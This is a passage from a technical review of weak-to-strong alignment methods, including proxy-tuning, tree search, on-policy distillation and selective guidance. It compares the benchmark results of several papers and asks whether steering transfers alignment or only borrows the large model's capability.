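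priority = R + c × P × √(visits to the parent) / (1 + visits to the node) × (1 + w × H)

R is the best score found through that node so far, and P is the probability the strong model gives to the text leading there. H is the entropy of the strong model's predictions, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible tokens, and c and w are constants. The formula favours branches that score well and probable branches that the system has rarely visited, especially where the strong model is uncertain. Because it uses P and H, the method needs access to the strong model's probabilities, whereas weak-to-strong search does not.

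Ding and colleagues tested eight models on instructions from the OpenAssistant dataset, using a tuned and an untuned one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 as the guide pair. A reward model trained for that dataset scored the answers, and the tuned guide alone received 0.64.

| Steered model | No steering | Chunk-level beam search | W2S-AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
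| Llama-3-8B | −0.68 | −0.56 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.75 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Tulu-2-7B | −0.13 | −0.73 | 0.72 |
| Tulu-2-7B-DPO | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Tree search improved all eight models and was the best method on six. Beam search was best on the other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Scoring with a second, general-purpose reward model gave the same best method for each model. The table also qualifies the 2024 results, because beam search with this guide pair made three of the eight models worse.

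Even with tree search, the untuned Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B scored lower on both reward models than the one-billion-parameter guide did alone. Untuned Llama models did much better under proxy-tuning, probably because adding logits can promote a token that the large model would rarely choose, whereas search can only select from continuations the large model writes.

GPT-2 was the guide on both the sentiment and summary tasks. On sentiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.79 with tree search and 4.36 with beam search. Passing the highest score up the tree was the design choice that mattered most. When Ding and colleagues passed the average up instead, as game-playing programs usually do, Llama-3-8B's summarisation score fell from 2.18 to 1.46. Averaging makes sense in a game because an opponent may block the best line of play, but this system only has to find one good answer.

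Proxy-tuning adjusts every token of an answer. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether that is necessary. They steer with a value model, which estimates from an unfinished answer how good the finished one will be. This estimate serves the same purpose as the log-ratio of an opening but requires only one model. They train the value model so that its estimates, averaged over an answer, match the reward that a separate reward model gives the whole answer. While the large model writes, the system multiplies the probability of each leading candidate token by exp(β × estimated value), where β now sets the strength of the steering.

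The system intervenes only where the large model's entropy exceeds a threshold, which worked best at about 1.0 across models and tasks. In the three-token example, the large model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90 with natural logarithms, so the system would not intervene. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. Hu and colleagues compared this rule with choosing tokens at random, steering only the beginning of the answer, and using the model's internal attention patterns. Entropy gave the best results at nearly every share of steered tokens. Steering the beginning worked fairly well on harmful requests when few tokens were steered, but it did less well on requests for help.

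Nearly all the models performed best with 20% to 80% of tokens steered, and going beyond that often made the answers worse. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the value model and to conflict between its estimates and the large model's predictions. Steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 sampling with roughly a quarter of the computation. With 20–40% of tokens steered, untuned Qwen3 models equalled or beat their officially tuned versions on most benchmarks. Untuned Llama-3 models caught up with their tuned versions on safety but trailed them on helpfulness and honesty. The main judge and the reward model that supplied the training signal both came from the Skywork series, so they may share biases, but GPT-4o ranked the methods in the same order.

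In the standard tests the value model was as large as the model it steered, so they are poor evidence about whether a small model can steer a larger one. Hu and colleagues also used a value model with 4 billion parameters to steer Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion, and one with 3 billion to steer Llama-3.1-8B. They report that steering remained effective and that results were often best when an even smaller share of tokens was steered. These size gaps are much smaller than in 2024, when GPT-2 steered models more than fifty times its size. A rule based on entropy also skips every token the large model is confident about, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of those tokens can have large effects on the rest of the answer.

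## Training and steering compared on one yardstick

A strong model that trains on weak labels has to fit thousands of them with one set of weights, so the correct labels on some questions can outweigh the mistakes on others. In a handful of runs with the confidence loss, Burns and colleagues found that the strong model generalized beyond its labels during training, matching the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on.

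A steered model has no such stage. Its weights stay fixed, so nothing it processes on one prompt can correct the guide pair's signal on another. Each log-ratio is added to the sum with any mistakes uncorrected. Mistakes also accumulate over the length of an answer. If a guide pair pushed a wrong token to the top at 1% of positions, independently, a 200-token answer would have an 87% chance of containing at least one such error, and the model would continue the answer from that wrong token.

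Two features of the method limit the damage from the small model's errors. The subtraction removes any error that the small model makes equally before and after tuning. If both versions give a false date the same probability, its log-ratio is zero and its score depends only on the large model. The large model's probabilities also count in the sum, so a wrong adjustment has to be large enough to change the ranking of the tokens. Neither feature involves learning, so when a steered system beats its guide, the improvement comes from what the large model already predicted.

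### Training a student on the log-ratio

Some recent methods do train the strong model, but on the log-ratio instead of labels, and they show what steering is the counterpart of. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, wanted to avoid the cost of running reinforcement learning on every new large model, which must write a great many attempts at each problem. They ran it on a small model instead, using problems with checkable answers, and kept copies of the small model from before and after. These copies form a guide pair. The larger student then writes its own answers, and at each position training makes the tokens with a high log-ratio more likely, considering only tokens the student already ranks near the top. Written for whole answers, the quantity to maximise is

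average log-ratio of the student's answers − λ × KL(student ‖ student before training)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the preference-tuning objective with the log-ratio in place of the reward. With 1/λ as the steering strength α, the best possible student therefore has exactly the distribution that steering aims at: the large model's original probabilities L, tilted by the ratio of the tuned small model's probabilities T to the untuned one's, U. Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD) moves the student's weights towards this distribution once, while steering approximates it afresh for every answer.

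Steering is therefore the untrained counterpart of transferring a reward. Learning from weak labels is different because the labels are imperfect evidence about a rule, and a student can do well by not fitting them exactly. In reward transfer, the log-ratio is itself the target, so a student that reached the optimum would absorb all of the guide pair's errors, weighed against its own earlier preferences.

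Training on the log-ratio can still carry over to new text, which steering never needs to do because the guide pair scores everything the model writes. Feng and colleagues trained on only the first 2,000 tokens of each answer and found that the student's preferences shifted in the intended direction over about 16,000 tokens. Training on 6,000 tokens shifted them further, but the student solved fewer contest problems (45.6%, compared with 48.8% after training on 2,000). They suspect that text late in a long answer is unfamiliar to both small models, which makes the log-ratio large but unreliable. A steered model runs the same risk whenever it writes text that neither small model would have produced.

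The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a secondary-school contest with 30 problems a year. The guide was a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B guide (reinforcement learning) | 28.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Direct-OPD) | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
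| R1-Distill-7B (Direct-OPD) | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (Direct-OPD) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

Two of the three students already scored higher than the tuned guide and still improved. When the team trained R1-Distill-7B to imitate the tuned guide's predictions, its score fell from 56.7% to roughly 50%, so the subtraction matters a lot. The strongest student's gains were small, such as 3.2 points on AIME 2025, which is about one problem.

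Training the small model and transferring the result to the large one takes about half as much computation as training the large model directly. A 1,500-step run of reinforcement learning took 160 hours on 32 graphics processors for the 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model. The transfer added about 4 hours on 8 processors. For most of the small model's checkpoints, the transfer also gave a higher score than direct training at a comparable elapsed time. A developer who already has the guide pair needs only the computation for the transfer.

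Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, had reached the same target distribution by another route. Their loss is the squared difference between two log-ratios, divided by the answer's length:

(γ × log(student/student before training) − log(T/U))²

The student trains on a fixed set of answers and learns to change each answer's probability in proportion to the change that tuning made in the small model. A scaling factor γ below 1 makes the student's change larger than the small model's. Training with a 1.5-billion-parameter small model raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%. The tuned small model itself won 4.0%. Tuning the 7B model directly on the same preference data left it at 39.3%. Its average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 65.5% to 66.6%.

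Zhu and colleagues describe this as the strong model amplifying the weak model's alignment and say they cannot explain it. The size of the step may be part of the explanation. One of their dialogue experiments set γ to 0.1, which raises T/U to the tenth power. They report that the strong model did better with γ below 1 than with γ at 1.

Transferring the difference between two models helps a student much more when the difference comes from training on the task than when one model is simply larger or newer. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on the log-ratios of many model pairs and measured its average accuracy in eight mathematics contests, which began at 18.4%. With an untuned 1.7B model as the reference, a 4B model trained with reinforcement learning raised the student's accuracy by 25.9 points,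 while the same 4B model without that training raised it by only 3.4. Two other pairs that differed only in size had almost no effect, and a pair that differed in both size and generation added 8.2 points.

In three of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the student gained a lot but finished about level with its guide or below it. A guide that scored 44.7% brought the student to 45.3%, and one that scored 36.0% brought it to 36.6%. With a guide that had trained longer and scored 50.1%, the student reached only 46.6%. With two pairs built on the older Qwen2.5 models, the student finished 6.7 and 9.3 points above the guide. In the opposite direction, pairs of Qwen3 models left Qwen2.5 students within three points of where they began, unless the researchers replaced the untuned model in the pair with a Qwen2.5 model. A log-ratio from one family of models may therefore not help another, and the same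 caution presumably applies to steering.

### What token-by-token steering leaves out

The distribution that Direct-OPD and steering share is defined over whole answers. To draw from it one token at a time, a system would need the following probability for each candidate next token v:

L(v) × T(v)/U(v) × F(v), rescaled to add up to 1

F(v) is the ratio T/U for the rest of the answer, averaged over all the ways the large model might continue after v. Adding log-ratios to logits amounts to setting F to 1 for every token.

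When the large model is the untuned small model, F is 1, because the average of T/U weighted by U is the sum of the probabilities T over all continuations, which is 1. With any other large model, F varies from token to token.

In a two-token example, the first token is X or Y, and all three models give each a probability of 0.5. After Y, tuning has changed nothing, so F(Y) is 1. After X, tuning has raised the small model's probability of a good ending from 0.4 to 0.8, a ratio of 2, and lowered that of a poor ending from 0.6 to 0.2, a ratio of 1/3. The large model is better and would end well 90% of the time after X, so F(X) is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 1.83. The best distribution over whole answers therefore begins with X 65% of the time. Token-by-token steering begins with X only half the time, because the expected ratio under the untuned small model is 1 after either token, so the small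 model's log-ratio is the same for both.

The method undervalues openings that the large model could finish well but the small model could not, which is where a strong model would help most. Direct-OPD makes the same simplification. Feng and colleagues credit each token only with its own log-ratio, ignoring what follows, and call this a zero-discount surrogate. Search partly corrects the undervaluation because the large model writes a stretch of text before the guide pair scores it.

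### Rescoring proxy-tuning

Liu and colleagues measured proxy-tuning's progress from the untuned 70B model's performance, whereas the performance gap recovered (PGR) measures it from the guide's. The single-task percentages below do not appear in their paper but are calculated from the scores it published for Llama-2-70B.

| Task | 7B guide | Steered 70B | Directly tuned 70B | Gap closed, from the untuned 70B | PGR, from the guide |
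|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, chat guide | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97% | 70% |
| GSM word problems, chat guide | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 53% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice, chat guide | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65% | 27% |
| TriviaQA, guide trained on the task | 55.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 98% | 95% |
| GSM word problems, guide trained on the task | 40.6% | 53.9% | 67.9% | 76% | 49% |
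| CodexEval, code guide | 68.9% | 70.7% | 89.2% | 32% | 9% |
| StackOverflow problems, code guide | 53.6% | 50.6% | 67.6% | 28% | −21% |

PGR is lower on every task. The difference is large on instruction following because an untuned 70B model scores close to zero there, so nearly any chat model closes most of the gap to the tuned version. Measured from the guide, results vary widely by task, with trivia the best and code the worst. Trivia probably does well because a larger model stores more facts and the guide only has to get it to answer in the right form.

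Two of the original measurements have no usable PGR. On ToxiGen, neither the guide nor the directly tuned 70B model produced toxic text, so the formula divides zero by zero. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the tuned 70B model scored 79.6%, below the guide's 81.3%. The steered model beat both with 85.1%, but its PGR would be negative. PGR can't be computed for the GPT-3.5 experiment either, because it had no directly tuned version to serve as the strong ceiling.

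PGR has its own weakness when the strong model starts well ahead of the guide. On Arena-Hard, Zhu and colleagues' figures give a PGR of 129%, with the tuned 1.5B guide scoring 4.0% and the directly tuned 7B model 39.3%. But the 7B model scored 39.7% before any transfer, which already gives a PGR of 101%. The main tests of weak-to-strong search have the same problem, since most of the models being steered were better than their guides from the start. A fair evaluation of any scheme needs the strong model's starting score as well as the guide's score.

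These results also can't be used to rank steering against the training experiments of 2023. Steering's PGR of 49% on word problems is close to the half of the gap that GPT-4 typically recovered on language tasks when trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor, but the setups differ. The 70B model is only ten times the size of its guide, a far smaller difference than in 2023, and the 2023 language tasks required a classification, whereas word problems require a worked solution. A direct comparison would run both methods on the same pair of models and the same task.

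### When the large model overrules its guide

Whether a steered system ends up above or below its guide depends on which of them prevails where they disagree. Suppose the large model ranks token A above token B while the guide pair favours B. Dividing the steered probability of A by that of B shows that A stays ahead exactly when

L(A)/L(B) > ((T(B)/U(B)) / (T(A)/U(A)))^α

The left side is the large model's odds for A against B. The right side is the factor by which tuning raised B's probability in the small model, divided by the factor by which it raised A's.

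In the earlier three-token example, tuning multiplied B's probability by 1.75 and A's by 0.40. A stays the most likely token only if the large model's odds of A over B exceed 1.75/0.40, or about 4.4. Its odds were 0.6/0.3, or 2, so B became the most likely. If it had given A 0.75 and B 0.15, its odds would have been 5 and A would have stayed the most likely, though a system that samples would still write B about 40% of the time. Halving the steering strength lowers the threshold to about 2.1, and doubling it raises the threshold to about 19.

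Whether this guide pair can reverse a model's choice depends on the odds between the two tokens, which can differ from the model's overall confidence. A model might give A a probability of only 0.20 and B 0.02, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens. Its overall confidence is low, but its odds for A over B are 10, which is too high for this guide pair to reverse.

The inequality does not depend on which token is right. If A begins a correct fact and B begins a common misconception that tuning happened to encourage, strong odds for A in the large model keep the guide from introducing the mistake. If A begins compliance with a dangerous request and B begins a refusal, equally strong odds keep the guide from correcting the large model. Raising α strengthens the guide's influence in both cases, which makes the refusal more likely but also the misconception.

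The confidence loss in the 2023 experiments has a similar property. Once the student's own answer makes up more than half of the training target, as it did for the largest students, the supervisor's label can make the student less confident in that answer but can no longer reverse it. The supervisor's main chance to reverse an answer comes early, before the weight on the student's answer has risen. By then the student has begun to fit labels from many questions, and what it has learned from them shapes the answers that the loss later reinforces. A steered model's odds, by contrast, come only from pretraining, the prompt and the text so far.

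### Guides that act only some of the time

If the guide pair's errors enter the sum uncorrected, one remedy is to use the pair less often. Researchers have tried two opposite rules for deciding when to use it.

The first rule uses the guide when the large model is unsure. In a method called Nudging, an untuned large model writes by itself until its most likely token has a probability below 0.4, and then a small tuned model supplies the next token. In the three-token example, the large model gives A a probability of 0.6, so it would choose A without using the small model, whereas adding log-ratios would switch the choice to B.

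In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested Nudging with nine models on six benchmarks and found that some combinations improved on the untuned model while others did much worse. On three of the benchmarks, scores fell as the small model supplied a larger share of the tokens, with problems typically starting above about 20%. They suggest that the small model often struggles at the same points as the large one, and that its bad suggestions make the text harder for the large model to continue, which triggers more calls to the small model. However, this evidence is a correlation, which difficult questions could also produce by causing both low scores and frequent calls. Capping the share at 15% made results worse. For example, the score of a Gemma model guided by a Qwen model fell from 54% to 46% on word problems.

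Gan and colleagues propose mixing the two models' probabilities at the uncertain positions, giving the small model more weight when its own top token is more probable. They emphasise gains of up to 50%, but these come from samples of 100 questions, and the 50% gain is a rise from 10 correct answers to 15. On the full test sets, no score rose by more than two points, which is within the margin of error. The paper also reports 29% for one pair of models on word problems in its main results, but 12% for what appears to be the same setting in a test of the method's parameters. So there is fair evidence that unreliable guidance does harm, but little that this way of mixing fixes the problem.

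The opposite rule listens to the guide only when the guide is sure. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, worked with a tiny model of 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each token a larger model proposes. When they measured how sure it was, its entropy sat close to the maximum for a choice between two options on most tokens. In other words it was nearly tossing a coin, and the original method let it intervene everywhere. Their system, TUSA, computes for each proposed token

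score = (maximum entropy − the guide's entropy) × rarity of the token

and consults the guide only when the score is high compared with those of recent tokens. Common words such as "the" score near zero. Depending on the benchmark, the guide stayed active on roughly 45% to 60% of tokens.

An automatic judge preferred the selective version to the always-active one by an average of 4.9 points on AlpacaEval and 5.6 on a second benchmark of general requests, counting wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons. The selective version also beat one that skipped the same proportion of tokens at random, so the choice of tokens matters. But certainty contributed less to this than the title suggests. With the guide's confidence alone and no rarity term, the advantage over the always-active version was between 0 and 4.5 points, compared with 4.5 to 11 for the full score.

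In safety tests on three sets of harmful requests, the judge usually preferred selective guidance to constant guidance overall, largely because it was more helpful. On harmlessness alone, selective guidance scored lower in nine of the fifteen combinations of model and test set. The overruling condition would lead us to expect this, because a rule that prevents mistaken interventions also prevents some correct ones. The tests covered base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues accept that the weak model's ability limits how well the combined system can handle subtle cases.

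Using the guide only when the large model has low confidence preserves the large model's knowledge, but it doesn't correct mistakes or harmful text that the large model produces with high confidence. Following the guide when the guide is confident can correct these, provided that its confidence is a sign that it is right. When a supervisor is much weaker than the model it oversees, the reliability of its confidence is hardest to establish on the questions that matter most.

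Another option is to check whether training pushed the guide in a consistent direction. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), from Alibaba Cloud, does this when training a student on the log-ratio. It compares the small model at the start, middle and end of its reinforcement learning, and reduces the signal passed to the student where the early and late changes in the small model's preferences point in opposite directions. This takes one extra scoring pass. In all six combinations of subject and student, the method had the best average of the distillation methods tested. The check doesn't require a student, so a steered system could in principle use it too.

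The schemes also differ in what they demand of a developer and in how long their effects last.

| Scheme | Access to the strong model | Cost | How long the effect lasts | Main source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on weak labels | Weights | Labelling, then one fine-tuning run | Until someone retrains the model | Patterned label errors that the student can copy, especially with long training |
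| Training on the log-ratio (Direct-OPD, weak-to-strong preference optimization) | Weights | Tuning the small model, then a short run on the large one | Until someone retrains the model | The log-ratio itself, above all on text unfamiliar to both small models; mismatched model families |
| Adding the log-ratio to logits (proxy-tuning) | Next-token probabilities and, usually, a shared vocabulary | Two small models running beside the large one for every token | Only while the guide pair runs | The log-ratio at each token, with no account of how the large model would continue |
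| Searching with the log-ratio | Text samples | Several drafts per answer, each scored by both small models | Only while the guide pair runs | Drafts ranked in the wrong order; good answers that the large model never writes |
| Guidance at selected tokens (Nudging, TUSA) | Next-token probabilities | A check at each token and a small model at some of them | Only while the guide runs | Bad decisions about when to intervene, and the guide's mistakes when it does |

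## Alignment transferred or capability borrowed

When a steered model scores higher than its guide, the score does not show what the guide pair contributed. The pair might have given the large model an aim, made it use knowledge it already had, or only changed the form of its answers. Each explanation would lead us to expect something different from a model whose work no person can check.

### Three readings of a successful result

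Suppose a developer tunes a small model to write secure code. The resulting guide pair favours code without simple vulnerabilities, such as a password stored in plain text, but neither small model can recognise subtle vulnerabilities. The developer uses the pair to steer a much larger model, and the larger model's score on a security test rises.

If the steering transfers alignment, the large model's programs will contain fewer simple vulnerabilities and also fewer of the subtle ones that the two small guide models cannot judge.

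If steering borrows capability, the steered system will use the large model's knowledge to write more complicated programs than the guide could. It will avoid simple vulnerabilities, but subtle ones will appear about as often as in the large model's own code.

Steering may also have changed only format and style. The large model would then write the same programs as before, but answer the request directly, lay out the code properly and stop when it has finished. Untuned models often fail to do these things, so the score can rise a lot. If this explanation is right, a prompt containing a few well-formatted examples should produce most of the same gain.

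To distinguish transferred alignment from borrowed capability, an experimenter would need questions on which the guide pair ranks good and bad answers no better than chance, and a large model that often gives the bad answer without steering. If steering then produced more good answers, that would be evidence of alignment transfer, provided that a prompt demonstrating the right format did not produce the same improvement. Steering experiments usually report averages over a whole benchmark, combining questions the guide pair can judge with questions it cannot. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and concerns what tuning changes in a model.

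### Which words tuning changes

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 queries, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the untuned Llama-2-7B the same preceding text and recorded where it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The untuned model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

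The remaining tokens were mostly words that organise an answer or set its tone, such as "Here", "However" and "Remember", and words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the untuned model's top-ranked tokens matched the tuned model's for the name "Chihuahua" and most details of the animal's size. The two models differed most in the first few tokens and agreed more as the answer went on. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it an assistant's style.

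These percentages can mislead. The untuned model received the chat model's words up to each position, so the percentages measure how often the two models agree once a good answer is under way, not how often the untuned model would have reached that answer by itself. Even when only 7.8% of positions change, a 200-token answer contains about 16 changed tokens, and one of them, such as "Sorry" in place of "Sure", can alter the rest of the answer.

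Liu and colleagues compared the untuned Llama-2-13B with the same model steered by proxy-tuning, and measured how much steering raised the probability of each token the steered model chose. In solutions to word problems, the average rise was 0.131 for tokens to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 for tokens to the right, where only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, the largest rises came in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide".

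Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the view that instruction-tuning affects reasoning and style more than knowledge. The word-problem comparison is weaker evidence than the gap suggests. After "16 − 3 − 4 =", an untuned model probably already gives the right result a high probability, which leaves little room for steering to raise it.

If tuning mostly changes a model's style, a prompt that demonstrates that style should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues placed a general instruction and three carefully styled examples before each query. On their own set of 1,000 instructions, an untuned Llama-2-70B with this prompt matched or beat the tuned chat version.

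Song and colleagues used the same prompt as a baseline for their own method, in which a tuned 3B model writes the opening of each answer. Llama-3.1-70B answered 48.4% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully on its own, 86.9% with the prompt, and 86.1% with the small model's openings, so the gain in truthfulness did not require a small model. The small model did improve harmlessness more than the prompt. On a set of conversations about harmful topics, the 70B model beat reference answers 81.7% of the time with the prompt and 98.5% of the time with the small model's openings.

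### How much of alignment a single layer can hold

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part directly. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, without changing how it relates the words of a text to one another. To extract it, they froze every layer of an untuned model except the last, which converts the model's internal representation of the text into logits. They then trained an adjustment to that layer to match the aligned version's predictions. The adjustment can change which token the model picks without changing how the model processes the text.

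With Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustment alone removed all measured toxicity and all harmful answers. On average, it also recovered 58% of full alignment's gain on word problems and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA. It matched the aligned model's predictions almost exactly for roughly the first ten tokens, where alignment had changed them most, and less closely later in the answer.

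In one arithmetic word problem, adjusting the last layer improved the model's method but did not give it the right answer. A customer buys pastries costing $204, $160 and $330. The untuned model added three of the prices in the question and answered $203. With the adjusted last layer, the model adopted the new style of working step by step and found all three subtotals correctly, but added them up to $894. The aligned model wrote the correct total, $694, choosing a 6 where the untuned model would have written an 8.

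Chen and colleagues then moved the adjustment from a small model to a larger one. Because the last layer of a 7B model does not fit a 13B model, they trained a linear map that takes the untuned 7B model's highest logits as input and predicts how alignment would change all of that model's logits. They attached this map to the untuned 13B model.

| Llama-2-13B | Word problems solved | Toxicity score | Harmful answers | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
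|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| With its own adjusted last layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| With the map from the 7B model | 16.8% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| Chat version | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

The map recovered about 40% of the chat version's gain on word problems and 67% of its gain on TruthfulQA. It also eliminated harmful answers without ever processing the request, which matters more for the three readings. Its only input is the list of tokens the 13B model rates most likely to come next. It can make a refusal more likely when those predictions resemble the ones that preceded refusals in training, but it cannot work out what an answer would lead to. A guide with no grasp of harm can therefore get a perfect score on this safety test, so such scores can't be evidence of alignment transfer.

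The study probably overstates how shallow alignment is in general. The training questions came from the same four benchmarks as the tests, so the adjustment may have learned patterns specific to them. The last layer is also large. In Llama-2-7B it contains about 131 million weights, slightly more than the entire GPT-2 model that Zhou and colleagues used as a guide.

A further experiment suggests that refusal can be removed and restored largely separately from a model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B chat model on a small dataset known to undo its safety training, and the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 96%. Attaching the linear map brought that share down to 8%, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by one percentage point.

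### Truthful answers from the large model's knowledge

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023), Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues illustrate emulated fine-tuning, which uses the same formula as proxy-tuning, with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The untuned small model gives high probability to his birth year and to two cities. The tuned small model has learned to answer with a place, but not which city is correct, so the log-ratio lowers the probability of the year and raises that of both cities. The untuned large model favours the correct city over the other but also gives some probability to the year. After steering, it names the correct city.

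A broader test used 256 prompts from a set of everyday conversations and 256 questions that Reddit users had asked about science, history and daily life, with GPT-4 grading the answers. Averaged over three families of models, a large untuned model steered by a small guide pair closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. A small untuned model steered by a large pair closed more of the gap in helpfulness than the first combination did. GPT-4 judged helpfulness by estimating whether a critical user would be satisfied. The gain in factual accuracy came mostly from pretraining at scale, as capability borrowing predicts. But the size of the tuned model mattered for helpfulness, so a small guide does not carry everything that tuning a large model would add.

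This helps explain why the proxy-tuned 70B model was more truthful on TruthfulQA than the directly tuned one. Steering raised the 70B model's share of truthful answers from 60.0% to 92.3%. The steered 13B model was also more truthful than its directly tuned version (90.5% against 87.3%). TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, and an untuned model tends to go along with them. The guide pair raises the probability of phrases that reject the question's assumption, and the large model supplies a correct account of the facts.

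Declining to answer counts as truthful on this test, but more refusals can explain very little of the 70B model's gain in truthfulness, because steering lowered its share of informative answers by less than one percentage point.

The rise in truthfulness would be evidence that honesty was transferred only if the steered model answered truthfully on questions where the guide itself prefers the misconception. Liu and colleagues publish averages over all questions, which do not show how often that happened. The rise could instead mean that the large model already had the facts and needed only a prompt to contradict the questioner, as the results with Lin and colleagues' three examples suggest.

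### Long reasoning from a small guide

Reasoning models write out long chains of working, trying alternatives, checking intermediate results and going back when something is wrong. Developers usually produce this behaviour through expensive training. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small reasoning model could produce it in a large model that lacks it. They paired a 1.5B Qwen model trained on long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 with the version from before that training. They then added the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities to the logits of an untuned Qwen2.5-32B at a strength of 1.

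| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH, hardest level | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B guide | 16.2% | 18.8% | 51.2% | 47.5% | 28.9% | 36.2% | 33.1% |
| 32B, untuned | 14.6% | 8.3% | 57.2% | 44.7% | 36.9% | 48.3% | 35.0% |
| 32B, steered | 22.5% | 19.2% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 41.8% | 54.1% | 42.5% |
| 32B, tuned on 1,000 examples | 32.9% | 25.4% | 70.0% | 72.2% | 51.9% | 58.0% | 51.7% |
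| 32B, tuned on 800,000 examples | 45.8% | 35.0% | 76.9% | 72.7% | 55.6% | 75.4% | 60.2% |

The steered model beat both of its components on every benchmark, although it led the guide by less than half a point on AIME 2025. Zhang and colleagues report a relative gain of 21.5% over the untuned model, or 7.5 percentage points. Steering closed 45% of the gap to the 32B model tuned on 1,000 examples and 30% of the gap to the one tuned on 800,000.

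To see what had transferred from the small model to the large one, the researchers counted words associated with trying alternatives, backtracking and checking. The untuned 32B model almost never used these words before steering but used them often afterward. Counting words can't establish that a model is really checking its work, but two comparisons make the case stronger. When the researchers forced a 32B model to keep writing by inserting "Wait" each time it tried to stop, it repeated itself and became no more accurate. Putting a long worked example in the prompt made the answers longer and less accurate. Prompting reproduced the gain in truthfulness but not this one, so a change of style alone is a poor explanation.

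On one polynomial problem, the small guide model answered 100 and the untuned 32B model answered 55. The steered 32B model began writing a computer program, abandoned it, rechecked a substitution and reached the correct answer, 15. It got the habit of revisiting its work from the guide, but relied largely on its own algebra to reach the right answer. This is an effective case of capability borrowing, because the guide supplied a way of working that it could not use to solve the problem itself.

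After the researchers matched tokens with similar spellings across the vocabularies, the same guide improved Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models by up to 25.9 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Transfer between model families can therefore work, at least for a behaviour as general as checking one's work, although Wu and colleagues found that it often failed when they trained students on the log-ratio.

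Zhang and colleagues also trained the guide further on pairs of mathematics solutions, one from the guide and one from the large model, of which only one was correct. This raised the average mathematics score but lowered the code score from 54.1% to 52.4%. They attribute the drop to the guide having seen only mathematical preferences. The improvement stayed close to what the guide had practised, whereas alignment transfer would require improvement on cases the guide has never practised and cannot judge.

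Training a strong model on a weak model's reasoning produces a similar pattern. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7B mathematics model on solutions written by a 1.5B reasoning model. The teacher solved 59.0% of MATH benchmark problems, and the student solved 60.2% before fine-tuning. The student solved 71.2% after training on all the teacher's solutions and 79.0% after training only on those with correct answers, close to the 80.2% it reached with reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues found that well-structured reasoning mattered more than the teacher's size or accuracy, and that even partly incorrect solutions helped.

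The student still needed a teacher of some quality. Unfiltered solutions from a 0.5B teacher lowered its score to 52.0%. Even so, this result gets 41% on Yuan and colleagues' version of PGR, which uses reinforcement learning as the ceiling, because that version also ignores the student's starting score.

### A method indifferent to what it carries

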